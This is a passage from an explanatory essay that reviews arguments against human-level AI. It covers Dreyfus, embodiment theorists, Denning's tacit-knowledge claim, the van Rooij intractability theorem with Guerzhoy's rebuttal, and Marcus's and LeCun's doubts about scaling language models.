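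Dreyfus did worse on chess. An MIT program called Mac Hack soon beat him, and he protested, correctly, that he had never said a computer could not play. But he had put chess among the tasks that computers could manage only to a small extent. He had also argued that programs relying on rules of thumb would eventually reach a fundamental limit, not just a practical one.

The obstacle Dreyfus had in mind was exponential growth. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve levels ahead means examining 35¹² positions, or more than three billion billion. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, that would take over 500 years. But Deep Blue could stop examining a move as soon as it found one reply that refuted it. At best, this cuts the number to about twice 35⁶, or under four billion positions, which takes less than 20 seconds. The shortcut discards only moves that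 cannot change the final choice, so the program doesn't need a sense of which part of the board looks interesting. Human masters probably do focus on the interesting part of the board, as Dreyfus said, but he was wrong to infer that a machine would have to.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, call Dreyfus's paper astoundingly prescient for an outsider and say that he was often right for the right reasons. They think his main mistake was pushing his conclusions to extremes, and he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. He did expect further progress on simple formal problems. He also foresaw the strength of human-computer chess teams, writing that a player who could zero in and leave the counting out to a machine would be a formidable opponent. A reader was therefore too harsh in objecting that Dreyfus said "never" to everything, so that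 he was bound to be right for a while and his success shows no skill.

His later predictions, like the one about chess, were wrong. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, reports that Dreyfus thought computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can put into explicit instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins also ruled out computer drivers, though he thought the limit for computers was knowledge that belongs to a whole society. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

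Wollowski's lecture slides *Alchemy and AI* (2024) revisited the areas in which Dreyfus had found stagnation. By then neural networks outperformed people at games, translation and pattern recognition, and problem solving was the one exception. AI has since begun to produce original mathematics, so that exception has largely gone too. Dreyfus's evidence was about performance, which makes it relevant to human-level AI, but the performance limits he described have not held.

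### Do neural networks escape the argument?

Dreyfus died in 2017, before tools like ChatGPT were widely available, as Martin and Williams note in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*. The usual reply to him is that AI no longer uses rules that people write. The program AlphaGo Zero learned go by playing against itself, without anyone telling it what a promising position looks like. It judges positions with a neural network, which is much closer to zeroing in than anything in Deep Blue.

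Language is a harder test, because Dreyfus argued that no digital computer could handle it. The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the meaning of the context depends on the words in it. A program that needs exact meanings is therefore caught in a circle, because it must fix the meaning of every word before it can fix the meaning of any. He thought people avoid this circle by leaving meanings somewhat vague.

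The networks behind today's language models avoid it in a similar way. They represent each word as a long list of numbers, starting with a rough list for every word at once. In the sentence "She fished from the bank", the last word could refer to a river or to money. In a step called attention, the network takes numbers derived from "bank" and from each other word, multiplies them in pairs and adds the results. If "bank" gives (1, 2) and "fished" gives (2, 3), the score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8, while a word that gives (1, 0) scores only 1. Words with high scores have the most effect on the list for "bank", so "fished" moves it toward the river meaning. The network revises the lists for the other words at the same time, so no word has to become exact before the others can, and it repeats the process through many layers.

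Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That is a fair description of a neural network. Neural networks run on digital chips, though Dreyfus assumed that such a machine could not be digital. Each number inside the network is exact, but no single number has to stand for a definite meaning. Dreyfus was right that AI had to stop treating meaning as a set of explicit rules, but this did not require different hardware.

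By the 1990s Dreyfus had moved on to a new objection. He and his brother argued that the difficulty with neural networks was training them to generalize as people do. A network can learn something from its examples that its trainers never intended, and people avoid this because they share a sense of what matters. Unlike his argument about rules, this objection can be tested on learning systems, and it may be true of some networks but not others.

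*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning escapes the trap of explicit rules but argues that it falls into another by reducing context to calculation. According to the paper, a network can handle uncertainty, which is a matter of probabilities, but not ambiguity, by which it means situations that call for judgment from somebody with something at stake. If a grieving friend says "I'm fine", a model can estimate the chance that this is untrue, but it doesn't care about the friend. Sharkey and Ziemke make much the same complaint about AutoHans, their robot that finds the light without wanting to. This is a serious point about human-likeness, but it would bear on human-level AI only if it came with a prediction that a model's indifference makes its answers worse.

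### Prescott and Wilson: a brain in layers

Prescott and Wilson accept that neural networks have solved hard problems, including the structure of language. But they argue that current systems lack the organization of a brain and its connection to a body. According to the University of Sheffield's *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition*, disembodied AI is unlikely to resemble real brain processing however large its networks and datasets become. Prescott, a director of two robotics companies, thinks AI is much more likely to develop human-like cognition if robots let it sense and act in the world.

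The paper behind the announcement, Prescott and Wilson's *Understanding Brain Functional Architecture Through Robotics* (2023), reviews robots built to test theories of the brain. It starts from Kenji Doya's proposal that different parts of the brain specialize in different kinds of learning. In his account, the cerebellum learns by correcting errors, the basal ganglia learn from rewards, and the cerebral cortex finds patterns without being given the right answers.

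Prescott and Wilson add that evolution arranged the brain in layers, each with its own connection between the senses and the muscles. The lower layers are fast but inflexible, and the higher ones are slower but more adaptable. An animal that loses a higher layer keeps the abilities of the lower ones, though not the other way round. This makes a layered brain more robust than a strict hierarchy, in which the lower levels can do nothing without instructions from the top.

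Eye movements are one of their examples. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can direct the eyes even without a working cortex. The frontal eye fields, in the cortex, can direct them too, partly by influencing the colliculus. Both areas send signals to the basal ganglia, which can block any voluntary movement and so prevent an animal from attempting two incompatible actions at once.

Prescott and Wilson compare this arrangement to an hourglass. Many brain systems can prompt an action and many muscles can carry one out, but the link between them is narrow and has changed little during evolution. Because the shape of a wall socket stays fixed, manufacturers can invent new appliances and electricity companies can build new power stations without consulting one another. Evolution could likewise add new behaviors, or adapt the system to a new kind of body, without rebuilding that link.

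All vertebrates, including jawless fish, share this basic plan, which also shapes how each animal learns. Newborn primates have simple visual filters in the superior colliculus that pick out faces, giving the cortex many useful examples for learning to recognize individuals. A language model has no such help, since it typically repeats one kind of layer many times and begins training with random weights.

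Engineers can copy the brain's layered structure. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Prescott describes MiRo, a robot that hobbyists built from parts that came with a weekly magazine. They first assembled a "spinal" robot, then added a midbrain processor, and finally a cortical one that gave it some ability to learn, recognize patterns and navigate.

These robots are good evidence that brain-like control systems work, but not that other systems must fail. The paper does not discuss ChatGPT and contains no experiment on what happens to a disembodied network as it is trained on more data, so the claim about ever larger datasets is an inference from how brains work.

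One experiment in the review suggests that some of the organization can arise through training. Yamashita and Tani gave a humanoid robot a network with no separate modules, in which some units changed quickly and others slowly. An experimenter moved the robot's arms through sequences of actions, such as touching an object, moving it from side to side and clapping. The network learned to predict what the robot would sense and do next, and could then reproduce the sequences. The fast units came to represent individual movements, while the slow units changed mainly when the robot switched from one movement to another. When the researchers froze the fast units' connections, the network could still learn new sequences by adjusting the slow units' connections. The researchers had set the two speeds but had not designed this division of labor.

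Prescott and Wilson recommend a layered design chiefly as a way to understand the brain, which requires a model that is faithful to it. In 2025 Prescott's *Brain-inspired Cognitive Architectures for Robotics* still described how the brain's layered architecture coordinates perception and action as among the most challenging questions in science. Their evidence supports the claim that a machine is unlikely to think as people do unless it has something like a brain's organization and a connection to the world. They offer no evidence about whether a machine organized differently could do the same work. They are not skeptics about AI in general, since they propose a way it might succeed.

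### Denning and the violinist

Denning makes a stronger claim in *Turing's Mistake*, a book with a 2027 copyright date. He blames Alan Turing for two ideas that he thinks have misled the field since 1950: that intelligence can exist without a body, and so in software, and that a machine can demonstrate intelligence by imitating a person in conversation. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, sets out his reasons.

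His central concept is tacit knowledge, the skill and understanding that people cannot fully put into words. He finds it in common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and social and historical culture. A virtuoso violinist, he says, cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully. He says a robot might watch and imitate the violinist, but without a biological body it could not grasp how the musician or the audience feels.

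Denning's best historical evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it held 25 million entries but still lacked the background knowledge of a human expert. Goertzel's *Post-Embodied AI* (2004) illustrates why the task is so hard. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it, but if he gives her a cold, they may both have it. A programmer can add a rule that people lose the solid objects they give away, but that rule soon needs refining too. Cyc listed 14 senses of the word "in", but Goertzel thought they still missed its essential meaning.

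Denning derives what he calls the representation problem from cases like these. A computer can work only on data and instructions that somebody has encoded in a physical form. People cannot express their tacit knowledge, so they cannot encode it, and the machine cannot have it. Enlarging language models would not help, because they manipulate words, which are only symbols for the meanings behind them.

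The weak step in the argument is the inference that a machine cannot encode what people cannot express. A violinist who can't explain how to play can still make a recording, which contains the result of the skill in full detail. A neural network trained on thousands of recordings can pick up patterns in timing and tone that no musician has described. Language models learn grammar this way. Most native English speakers would say "a small red box" and not "a red small box", though few could state the rule, and the models get it right too. Cyc failed because people had to write everything down, which isn't necessary for a network that learns from examples.

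Denning says that artificial neural networks will develop their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to understand. If so, the representation problem does not prevent digital machines from having knowledge that nobody can put into words, though it might still prevent them from having the human kind. Denning says that people and machines will be "aliens across an uncrossable divide", which implies that machines will differ from people but not that they will be less capable.

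Some of Denning's examples concern human experience, and others concern ability. A robot that doesn't know how music feels lacks something human, but listeners could still prefer its playing. Physical skill and tact are abilities. Denning says that people rely on context to tell sarcasm from sincerity and anger from teasing. Researchers can test whether a machine does this as well as people do, and they already have some related results. The AI systems that out-persuaded professional canvassers had to respond to what each person said and how they said it. Denning's evidence makes a reasonable case that machines will not be human-like, but it does not establish the claim in the announcement's title, that human-level AI may be out of reach forever.

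But this does not reassure him. Like Sharkey, he worries more about machines that fall short of human intelligence than about superintelligent ones. He argues that networks of AI agents could cause severe problems, and that people may be unable to align them reliably with human intentions because so much of what people want goes unsaid. That warning applies even if he is wrong about the limits of AI, because machines that matched human intelligence could also misread unspoken wishes.

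### Is a body necessary or only useful?

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build his own general AI system, agreed in 2004 that bodies are extremely useful. Someone who has seen, held and eaten apples knows many things about them that no one writes down. Controlling a body is also good practice for planning, because it involves pursuing several goals over different lengths of time. But he did not think a mind needs a body, and he wanted AI systems to combine physical experience with conversation and stored knowledge.

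He pointed to Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and learned language from letters her teacher traced on her hand. She became an articulate writer and seems to have understood the world fully, so a mind does not need all the usual human senses. Her case is less helpful on whether a mind needs a body at all, because, as Goertzel noted, she had a human body, with its hunger, pain and sense of touch, and a human brain that included a visual cortex.

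Goertzel distinguished learning to think from learning to think like a human. He believed that an AI would need a body very much like ours to think like a human, because human thinking grows out of drives such as hunger and thirst and relationships such as those between parents and children. Stapleton's *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* reaches a similar conclusion from physiology. Signals from inside the body may affect perception from its earliest stages, so that a drink simply tastes delicious or a stranger seems nice. A system that is cognitive "in the way that we are" would therefore need an internal body, or perhaps an artificial equivalent that gives it values of its own. Someone can accept both arguments and doubt that AI will be human-like without predicting what it will be unable to do.

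Goertzel was too pessimistic about learning from language. He suspected that teaching a machine through conversation alone would be painfully slow. He also thought that learning common sense from the internet would be circular, because a machine would need common sense to understand the text. Language models learned common sense and how to understand text at the same time, from text, and most of them can work out who has the ball and who has the cold. This is stronger evidence against the need for a body than anything available in 2004.

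A defender of embodiment can answer that the people who wrote the text had bodies. When a model correctly predicts that a dropped glass will break, the prediction may depend on the experience of millions of people who have dropped one. This is probably true, and it suggests that such models will be weakest on subjects people have written least about, such as how much pressure it takes to hold a ripe tomato. But a defender who gives this answer also concedes that a machine can acquire much of what people learn through their bodies without having one.

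Aaron Sloman objected to the emphasis on embodiment partly because of its effect on research strategy. *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* argues that this emphasis had held up progress, because working with physical robots forces researchers to solve too many problems at once. It also argues that researchers had neglected the abstract features of the environment that an animal or a robot has to learn about. For example, a child who realizes that a closed ring cannot come off a closed loop of string has learned something about what is possible, beyond how rings and string feel. Sloman wanted to build human-like robots, so he was not dismissing bodies, but he thought researchers could make progress on some of the hardest parts of the problem without them.

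Many everyday tasks that remain difficult for machines are physical, such as riding a mountain bike along a forest trail, minding children in an unfamiliar house or caring for a frail person. Dreyfus and Denning would expect this, since these tasks all depend on know-how. But they also require dexterous hands, good sensors and reliable hardware, so a robot's failure at them does not by itself show that it lacks tacit knowledge.

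## Van Rooij and colleagues: the argument from computational complexity

Sharkey doubts that the mind is a computation, but Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, is willing to assume that it is. She still argues that engineers will not build a mind by machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that some program could behave as people do, though they note, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They argue that finding such a program by learning from data would take an impossible amount of time.

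They present this as a mathematical result, the Ingenia Theorem, named after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. From it they conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of a mind. Most skeptics rely on philosophy or on the failures of existing machines, but a proof is easier to assess because readers can check each step and assumption.

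### Tractable problems, hard problems and reductions

Suppose someone has weights of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 kilograms and wants to know whether any two of them total 15. They can try every pair and find that 6 and 9 do. Five weights make 10 pairs, and 100 weights make only 4,950. Computer scientists call a problem like this tractable, which means that some method solves it in polynomial time. The time that method takes grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input, such as n² or n³.

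The problem becomes much harder if the person may combine any number of weights. A hundred weights form 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Faster methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every set of weights. Checking a proposed answer is easy because it only takes addition. Problems whose solutions are easy to check make up a class called NP. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where finding a solution can mean trying many possibilities. The weights problem is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP.

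A reduction uses a solver for one problem to solve another. Suppose the person now wants to divide the same five weights into two equally heavy piles. The weights total 30, so a solver for the previous problem can look for a group that totals 15. It finds 6 and 9, and the other three weights make up the second pile. A fast solver for the previous problem would therefore also divide weights into equal piles quickly. If no fast method for dividing them exists, the previous problem has no fast solver either.

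NP-hardness concerns the worst case, because the method has to work on every input. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, anyone can reach a given total by starting with the heaviest weight and taking each one that still fits. According to the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI*, even a superintelligence could not solve arbitrary cases of an NP-hard problem efficiently, but it might solve a particular case by exploiting a regularity in it.

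### What Dr. Ingenia has to find

Dr. Ingenia wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and the situations are n digits long. A probability distribution, D, determines how often each pair comes up, and Ingenia can draw samples from it. The data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

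The goal is a program, A, that is at most K digits long, where K represents the available computer memory. The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks or machines of similar power. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow A itself to run in polynomial time, so that the difficulty cannot come from running the finished program. If B is the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ is the set of behaviors that people might show in situation s, then A must satisfy:

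Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random guess. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are suitable, guessing works 1% of the time. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which A must beat guessing. It can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, a margin of 1/n² is only one in a million when n = 1,000. The learning method may also fail on most runs, provided its probability of success, δ(n), does not shrink too quickly either.

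According to the theorem, no method can do this in polynomial time. The low bar makes the result stronger, since an engineer who cannot reliably beat guessing by one in a million cannot produce a convincing imitation of a person.

### The proof

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can sample strings of n digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k digits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 and c = ½, that margin is 1/2¹⁰⁰. The solver has to decide which is true, but the labels may follow a perfect rule and still look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

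Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Ingenia does have a fast learning method, M, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviors and one is right, so guessing works half the time.
2. Run M on samples to get a program.
3. Test that program on new samples and count its correct answers.
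4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds in one run out of 100, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%.
5. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it does not.

This answer is very probably right. If a perfect program exists, then in at least one of the runs M will almost certainly find a program that beats guessing. If no short program beats guessing, M cannot return one. Each step takes polynomial time, so M would give a fast way to solve a problem known to be NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist.

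The contradiction depends on the unproved assumption that no fast method, even one that uses randomness, can solve NP-hard problems. The proof has to rule out randomized methods because the procedure relies on random samples. The assumption would imply P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. A June post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) predicted that neither people nor machines would prove the conjecture in the writer's lifetime. OpenAI has since disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, but P ≠ NP is still open. Most specialists believe the conjecture, and the main objections to the theorem are not about this assumption.

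### Counting conversations

The paper uses conversation to show how quickly the number of situations grows. Van Rooij has pointed out that people often draw on something said fifteen minutes or even years earlier, so a machine cannot safely ignore what came before. As a rough illustration, if a speaker always has ten sensible choices for the next word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, which take less than a minute to say. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰. For 200 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations.

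No computer could store a reply to each of these conversations, and no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them. But learning does not require a list of every case. For example, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose two 50-digit numbers, counting those that begin with zeros, and a child who knows the sums of single digits and how to carry can add any pair. A good secret code for 100-digit messages has just as many possible inputs, but nobody can discover its rule from examples.

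The number of examples is not necessarily the obstacle, either. Suppose each situation has one right answer and some program of 1,000 binary digits always gives it. A program that is wrong more than 1% of the time has a probability of less than 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of getting 70,000 random examples right. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 digits, so the chance that any program this inaccurate gets them all right is less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below one in 10,000. A program of that length that fits all 70,000 examples is therefore almost certainly at least 99% accurate.

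Finding such a program is the hard part, because nobody can try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Van Rooij and colleagues list samples and time among the resources that would become astronomical, but in this simple case only the search time does. The practical question is whether a learning method can find a good program without searching blindly, which can't be inferred from the number of possible conversations.

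### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found a gap between the theorem and the claim about AI. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he objects to the step that uses M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behavior, but the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. M might learn human behavior and still fail on those labels, just as an interpreter who translates French perfectly may be unable to read a secret code. In that case there is no contradiction.

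The proof does work if M has to learn every distribution of this kind, which is how the paper's appendix describes M. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists already knew in outline from work Leslie Valiant began in 1984. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and say it has no special connection to human cognition.

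Human behavior is far from arbitrary. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and speakers rarely produce random strings of letters. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. This is the closest the authors come to an answer, but it is not enough, because the restriction still allows labels that come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner can infer almost nothing from examples. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behavior is that hard to learn from examples.

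A defender of the proof could look for human behavior that is this hard to learn, such as computing a hash function with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy replies that people need the paper because their working memory is limited, and that a learner that sees the intermediate steps may have a much easier task. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result without the key. A machine also does not have to work out a published algorithm from its outputs if the training data include the code. To repair the proof this way, a defender would have to find behavior that no machine can feasibly learn and show that it matters for human-level AI.

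### Tasks that machines already learn

Guerzhoy points out that replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout the proof would not change the mathematics. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. If the argument were sound, it would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable too, but a neural network learned to do so with impressive accuracy in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

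A gray image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different forms, but the brightness task is easy. A program can calculate the average brightness of each example and set a cutoff between the dark and bright groups. It can misclassify a new image only if the image's average brightness falls between those of the brightest dark example and the dimmest bright one. After 1,000 random examples, on average at most about 0.2% of new images will fall in that gap.

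This program succeeds because its designer built it to look at average brightness. Researchers call a built-in preference for certain kinds of rule an inductive bias. No bias is best for every problem, but the right one can make a particular problem easy. The 2012 network looked for the same small patterns all over an image, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy grants that researchers may never find the biases AGI would need, but says nobody has proved them impossible.

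Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI already seems to work. They call today's systems "decoys", which appear human-like in casual tests but turn out to be very different in rigorous ones. They argue that the systems' performance cannot scale up to human level, and that the systems will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve. Building a mind one ability at a time would not help either, they argue, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would also be a fast way to make the whole. Both conclusions depend on applying the theorem to human behavior, so they share the gap that Guerzhoy found.

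The paper also distinguishes games such as chess, which have a fixed board and rules, from abilities such as language and perception, which must handle an unlimited range of situations. The proof doesn't use this distinction, and the brightness rule works on images of any size. Both facts count against a defender's possible reply that ImageNet belongs with chess.

A system can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still perform very well. If each situation is described by 1,000 binary digits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations. A system that fails in one out of every thousand is wrong in about 2⁹⁹⁰ of them, but if all are equally likely, it is right 99.9% of the time.

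If the theorem did apply to human behavior, AI systems could not reliably do even slightly better than random guessing in complex situations. A program that types five random letters will answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France about once in 12 million tries. Language models get this right almost every time, and they also give sensible replies to questions many pages long. Rigorous tests may show that a model makes mistakes no person would make, which is good evidence that it is not human-like, but not that its replies are as bad as random ones.

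In a 2026 article on combining psychology with AI, which Radboud University publicized, Van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot realistically approximate the full range of human cognition. They do not appear to have published an answer to Guerzhoy.

### Evolution and children

Some readers asked how evolution could have produced human minds if the task is intractable. A defender can answer that natural selection favored whatever survived and reproduced, and human behavior was one of the results. Evolution did not have to match samples of human behavior, as Ingenia's problem requires.

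This answer defends the theorem but weakens it as an argument against AI, since engineers do not have to match human behavior either. The go program AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own games, without any human games to copy. Such feedback can make a search much easier. For example, a ten-digit combination lock has 10 billion possible combinations, but if it clicks whenever a digit is right, 100 tries are enough. Ingenia learns only from samples of what people do, whereas companies also train their models on whether an answer was correct.

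Children are a more direct problem for the argument, because they learn much of their language and manners from examples of what other people do. The paper assumes that thinking is computation and allows Ingenia any learning method, so the method a child's brain uses is allowed. If human behavior were as hard to learn as the worst cases in the theorem, children could not learn it.

One could reply, correctly, that children begin with brains that evolution has already shaped. But this means that something with the right inductive bias can learn human behavior, which is Guerzhoy's point. Engineers might still take centuries to find a bias that works as well as a child's, and the theorem doesn't include an estimate of how long that would take.

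### From a theorem to a date

Under the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems, the theorem shows that no fast method can learn every efficiently sampled distribution even slightly better than chance. This holds even when a short program could predict the distribution. The theorem is also a fair reply to anyone who calls AGI mathematically inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that such a person would need a method guaranteed to find AGI in a realistic time, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2047 is not claiming that it is guaranteed.

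Engineers often succeed at hard problems without an efficient algorithm that works in every case. Airlines schedule crews and chipmakers check designs with programs that solve many practical cases of NP-hard problems but would fail on some others. The post on the Computational Complexity blog says that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equaled NP, while encryption remains unbroken.

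To support a prediction about dates, the argument would need a mathematical description of human behavior, or at least of some feature that makes it hard to learn. It would have to show that typical cases are hard, not just the worst ones. It would also have to cover machines that learn from feedback and explanations as well as from samples of behavior.

Even then, a forecast would need numbers. Tractability describes how the work grows as situations become longer without limit, but people deal with situations of limited length. For n = 10,000, an exponential method that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps needs only about three, while a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10⁴⁰. A forecast for 2040 would require estimating how many operations it takes to learn human-level abilities and comparing that with the computing power likely to be available by then. Guest said when the paper appeared that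 natural resources would run out long before machine learning could produce AGI, but that claim needs an operation count, which the theorem does not provide.

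## Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun: the limits of scaling language models

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun object to the way companies have pursued human-level AI, by scaling up language models. Their objection is narrower than that of van Rooij and colleagues, who tried to rule out every way of building a human-like mind by machine learning. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks networks are the right tool but cannot learn how the world works by predicting text. Neither thinks human-level AI is impossible. Marcus called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). LeCun said in 2024 that his own approach would take years,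 and perhaps a decade, to work.

### Copying odd numbers

In the 1990s Marcus trained small neural networks to repeat a number, a task that a young child could do. The numbers were in binary, and all the training examples were even. Marcus recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that the networks could then copy some even numbers they had not seen, but systematically failed on odd ones. Even binary numbers end in 0 and odd ones in 1. Each output digit in such a network has its own weights, and the correct last digit during training was always 0. Given 0111 (seven), the network would tend to return 0110 (six).

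In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that people think with rules in which a symbol can stand for anything, and that the popular neural networks of the time could not represent such rules. For example, a person who sees an input of 4 produce 4 and an input of 10 produce 10 guesses that any number x will produce x. Marcus concluded that networks are good at interpolation, or filling gaps between familiar examples, and bad at extrapolation, or going beyond them.

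The experiment does not apply directly to language models, which use the same weights at every position in a text. What they learn about copying in one place also works in another, and today's models can repeat random strings they have never seen. Marcus thinks the general weakness remains. He cites *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper in which Mirzadeh and five colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that models' scores fell. They also added irrelevant remarks, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five, and one model's score dropped by about 65 points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, lost far less, so the weakness was already shrinking when the paper appeared.

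### From "hitting a wall" to the Royal Society

By 2020 Marcus had a plan for fixing the problem. It began with hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols, usually called neurosymbolic AI, and then added stored knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. A reader of a detective novel uses a world model to keep track of who is in the house and who knows about the knife. Marcus thought a system without a world model would lose track of such things, even if it wrote fluently.

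His best-known essay, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. In it he proposed hybrid AI, which combines deep learning with symbols, and rejected relying on either alone, as Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) recounts. He also argued that scaling laws were only observed trends, which might stop, and that larger networks would not solve the core problems.

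ChatGPT came out eight months later. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. This improvement is strong evidence against a wall in 2022, but weaker evidence against Marcus's claim about the core problems, because GPT-4's output still included made-up facts.

Marcus restated his case at the Royal Society in London on October 2, 2025, at an event for the 75th anniversary of the Turing test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him saying that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. He called language models flawed imitators that benefit from the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to credit a program with a mind. As evidence, he cited models that mislabeled the parts of an elephant and drew five hands when asked for three. He said that Meta's Llama 4 had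 fallen short of the scaling curve and that GPT-5, after three years of promotion, was "just okay".

He also argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. His favorite AI system was AlphaFold 3, a specialized program that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. He suggested that people might not need AGI for now.

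Marcus told the audience that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, now agreed with him. Sutton had argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He had publicly thanked Marcus for his criticism of language models, and he accepts that they fall short. But he told Nature, in an article republished by Scientific American, that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element, as Marcus proposes, was "probably a mistake".

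### What a scaling law predicts

Jared Kaplan, a physicist who helped discover scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, describes them as a predictable relationship between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it. Kaplan (2025), in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, presents scaling as a route to the goal in the title. One widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

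L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

- L is the average prediction error. For each token (a word or part of a word), the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 5% gives an error of 3.0, and 50% gives 0.69.
- N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
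- 1.69 is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The other numbers are constants fitted to data. Besiroglu and colleagues later re-estimated them and got somewhat different values, but kept the form of the equation.

Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives it an error of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.9367. Doubling the parameters multiplies the middle term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and lowers the total by 0.9%, to 1.9192. This means the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 14.7%. Doubling the training text as well lowers the error by 2.4% in all, but requires about four times the original computing.

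Under the scaling law, each doubling of the parameters helps less than the last, so a company that reports diminishing returns has not shown that the law has failed. Marcus made a different claim about Llama 4, that it did worse than the law predicts.

The formula contains no term for arithmetic, planning or honesty. Suppose a model can predict one token in 10,000 only by solving a hard problem, and the probability it assigns to that token rises from 1% to 90%. Its error on the token falls by 4.5, but its average error falls by only 0.00045, about a fortieth of the effect of doubling Chinchilla's parameters. The curve could therefore look almost the same whether or not a model gains an important ability.

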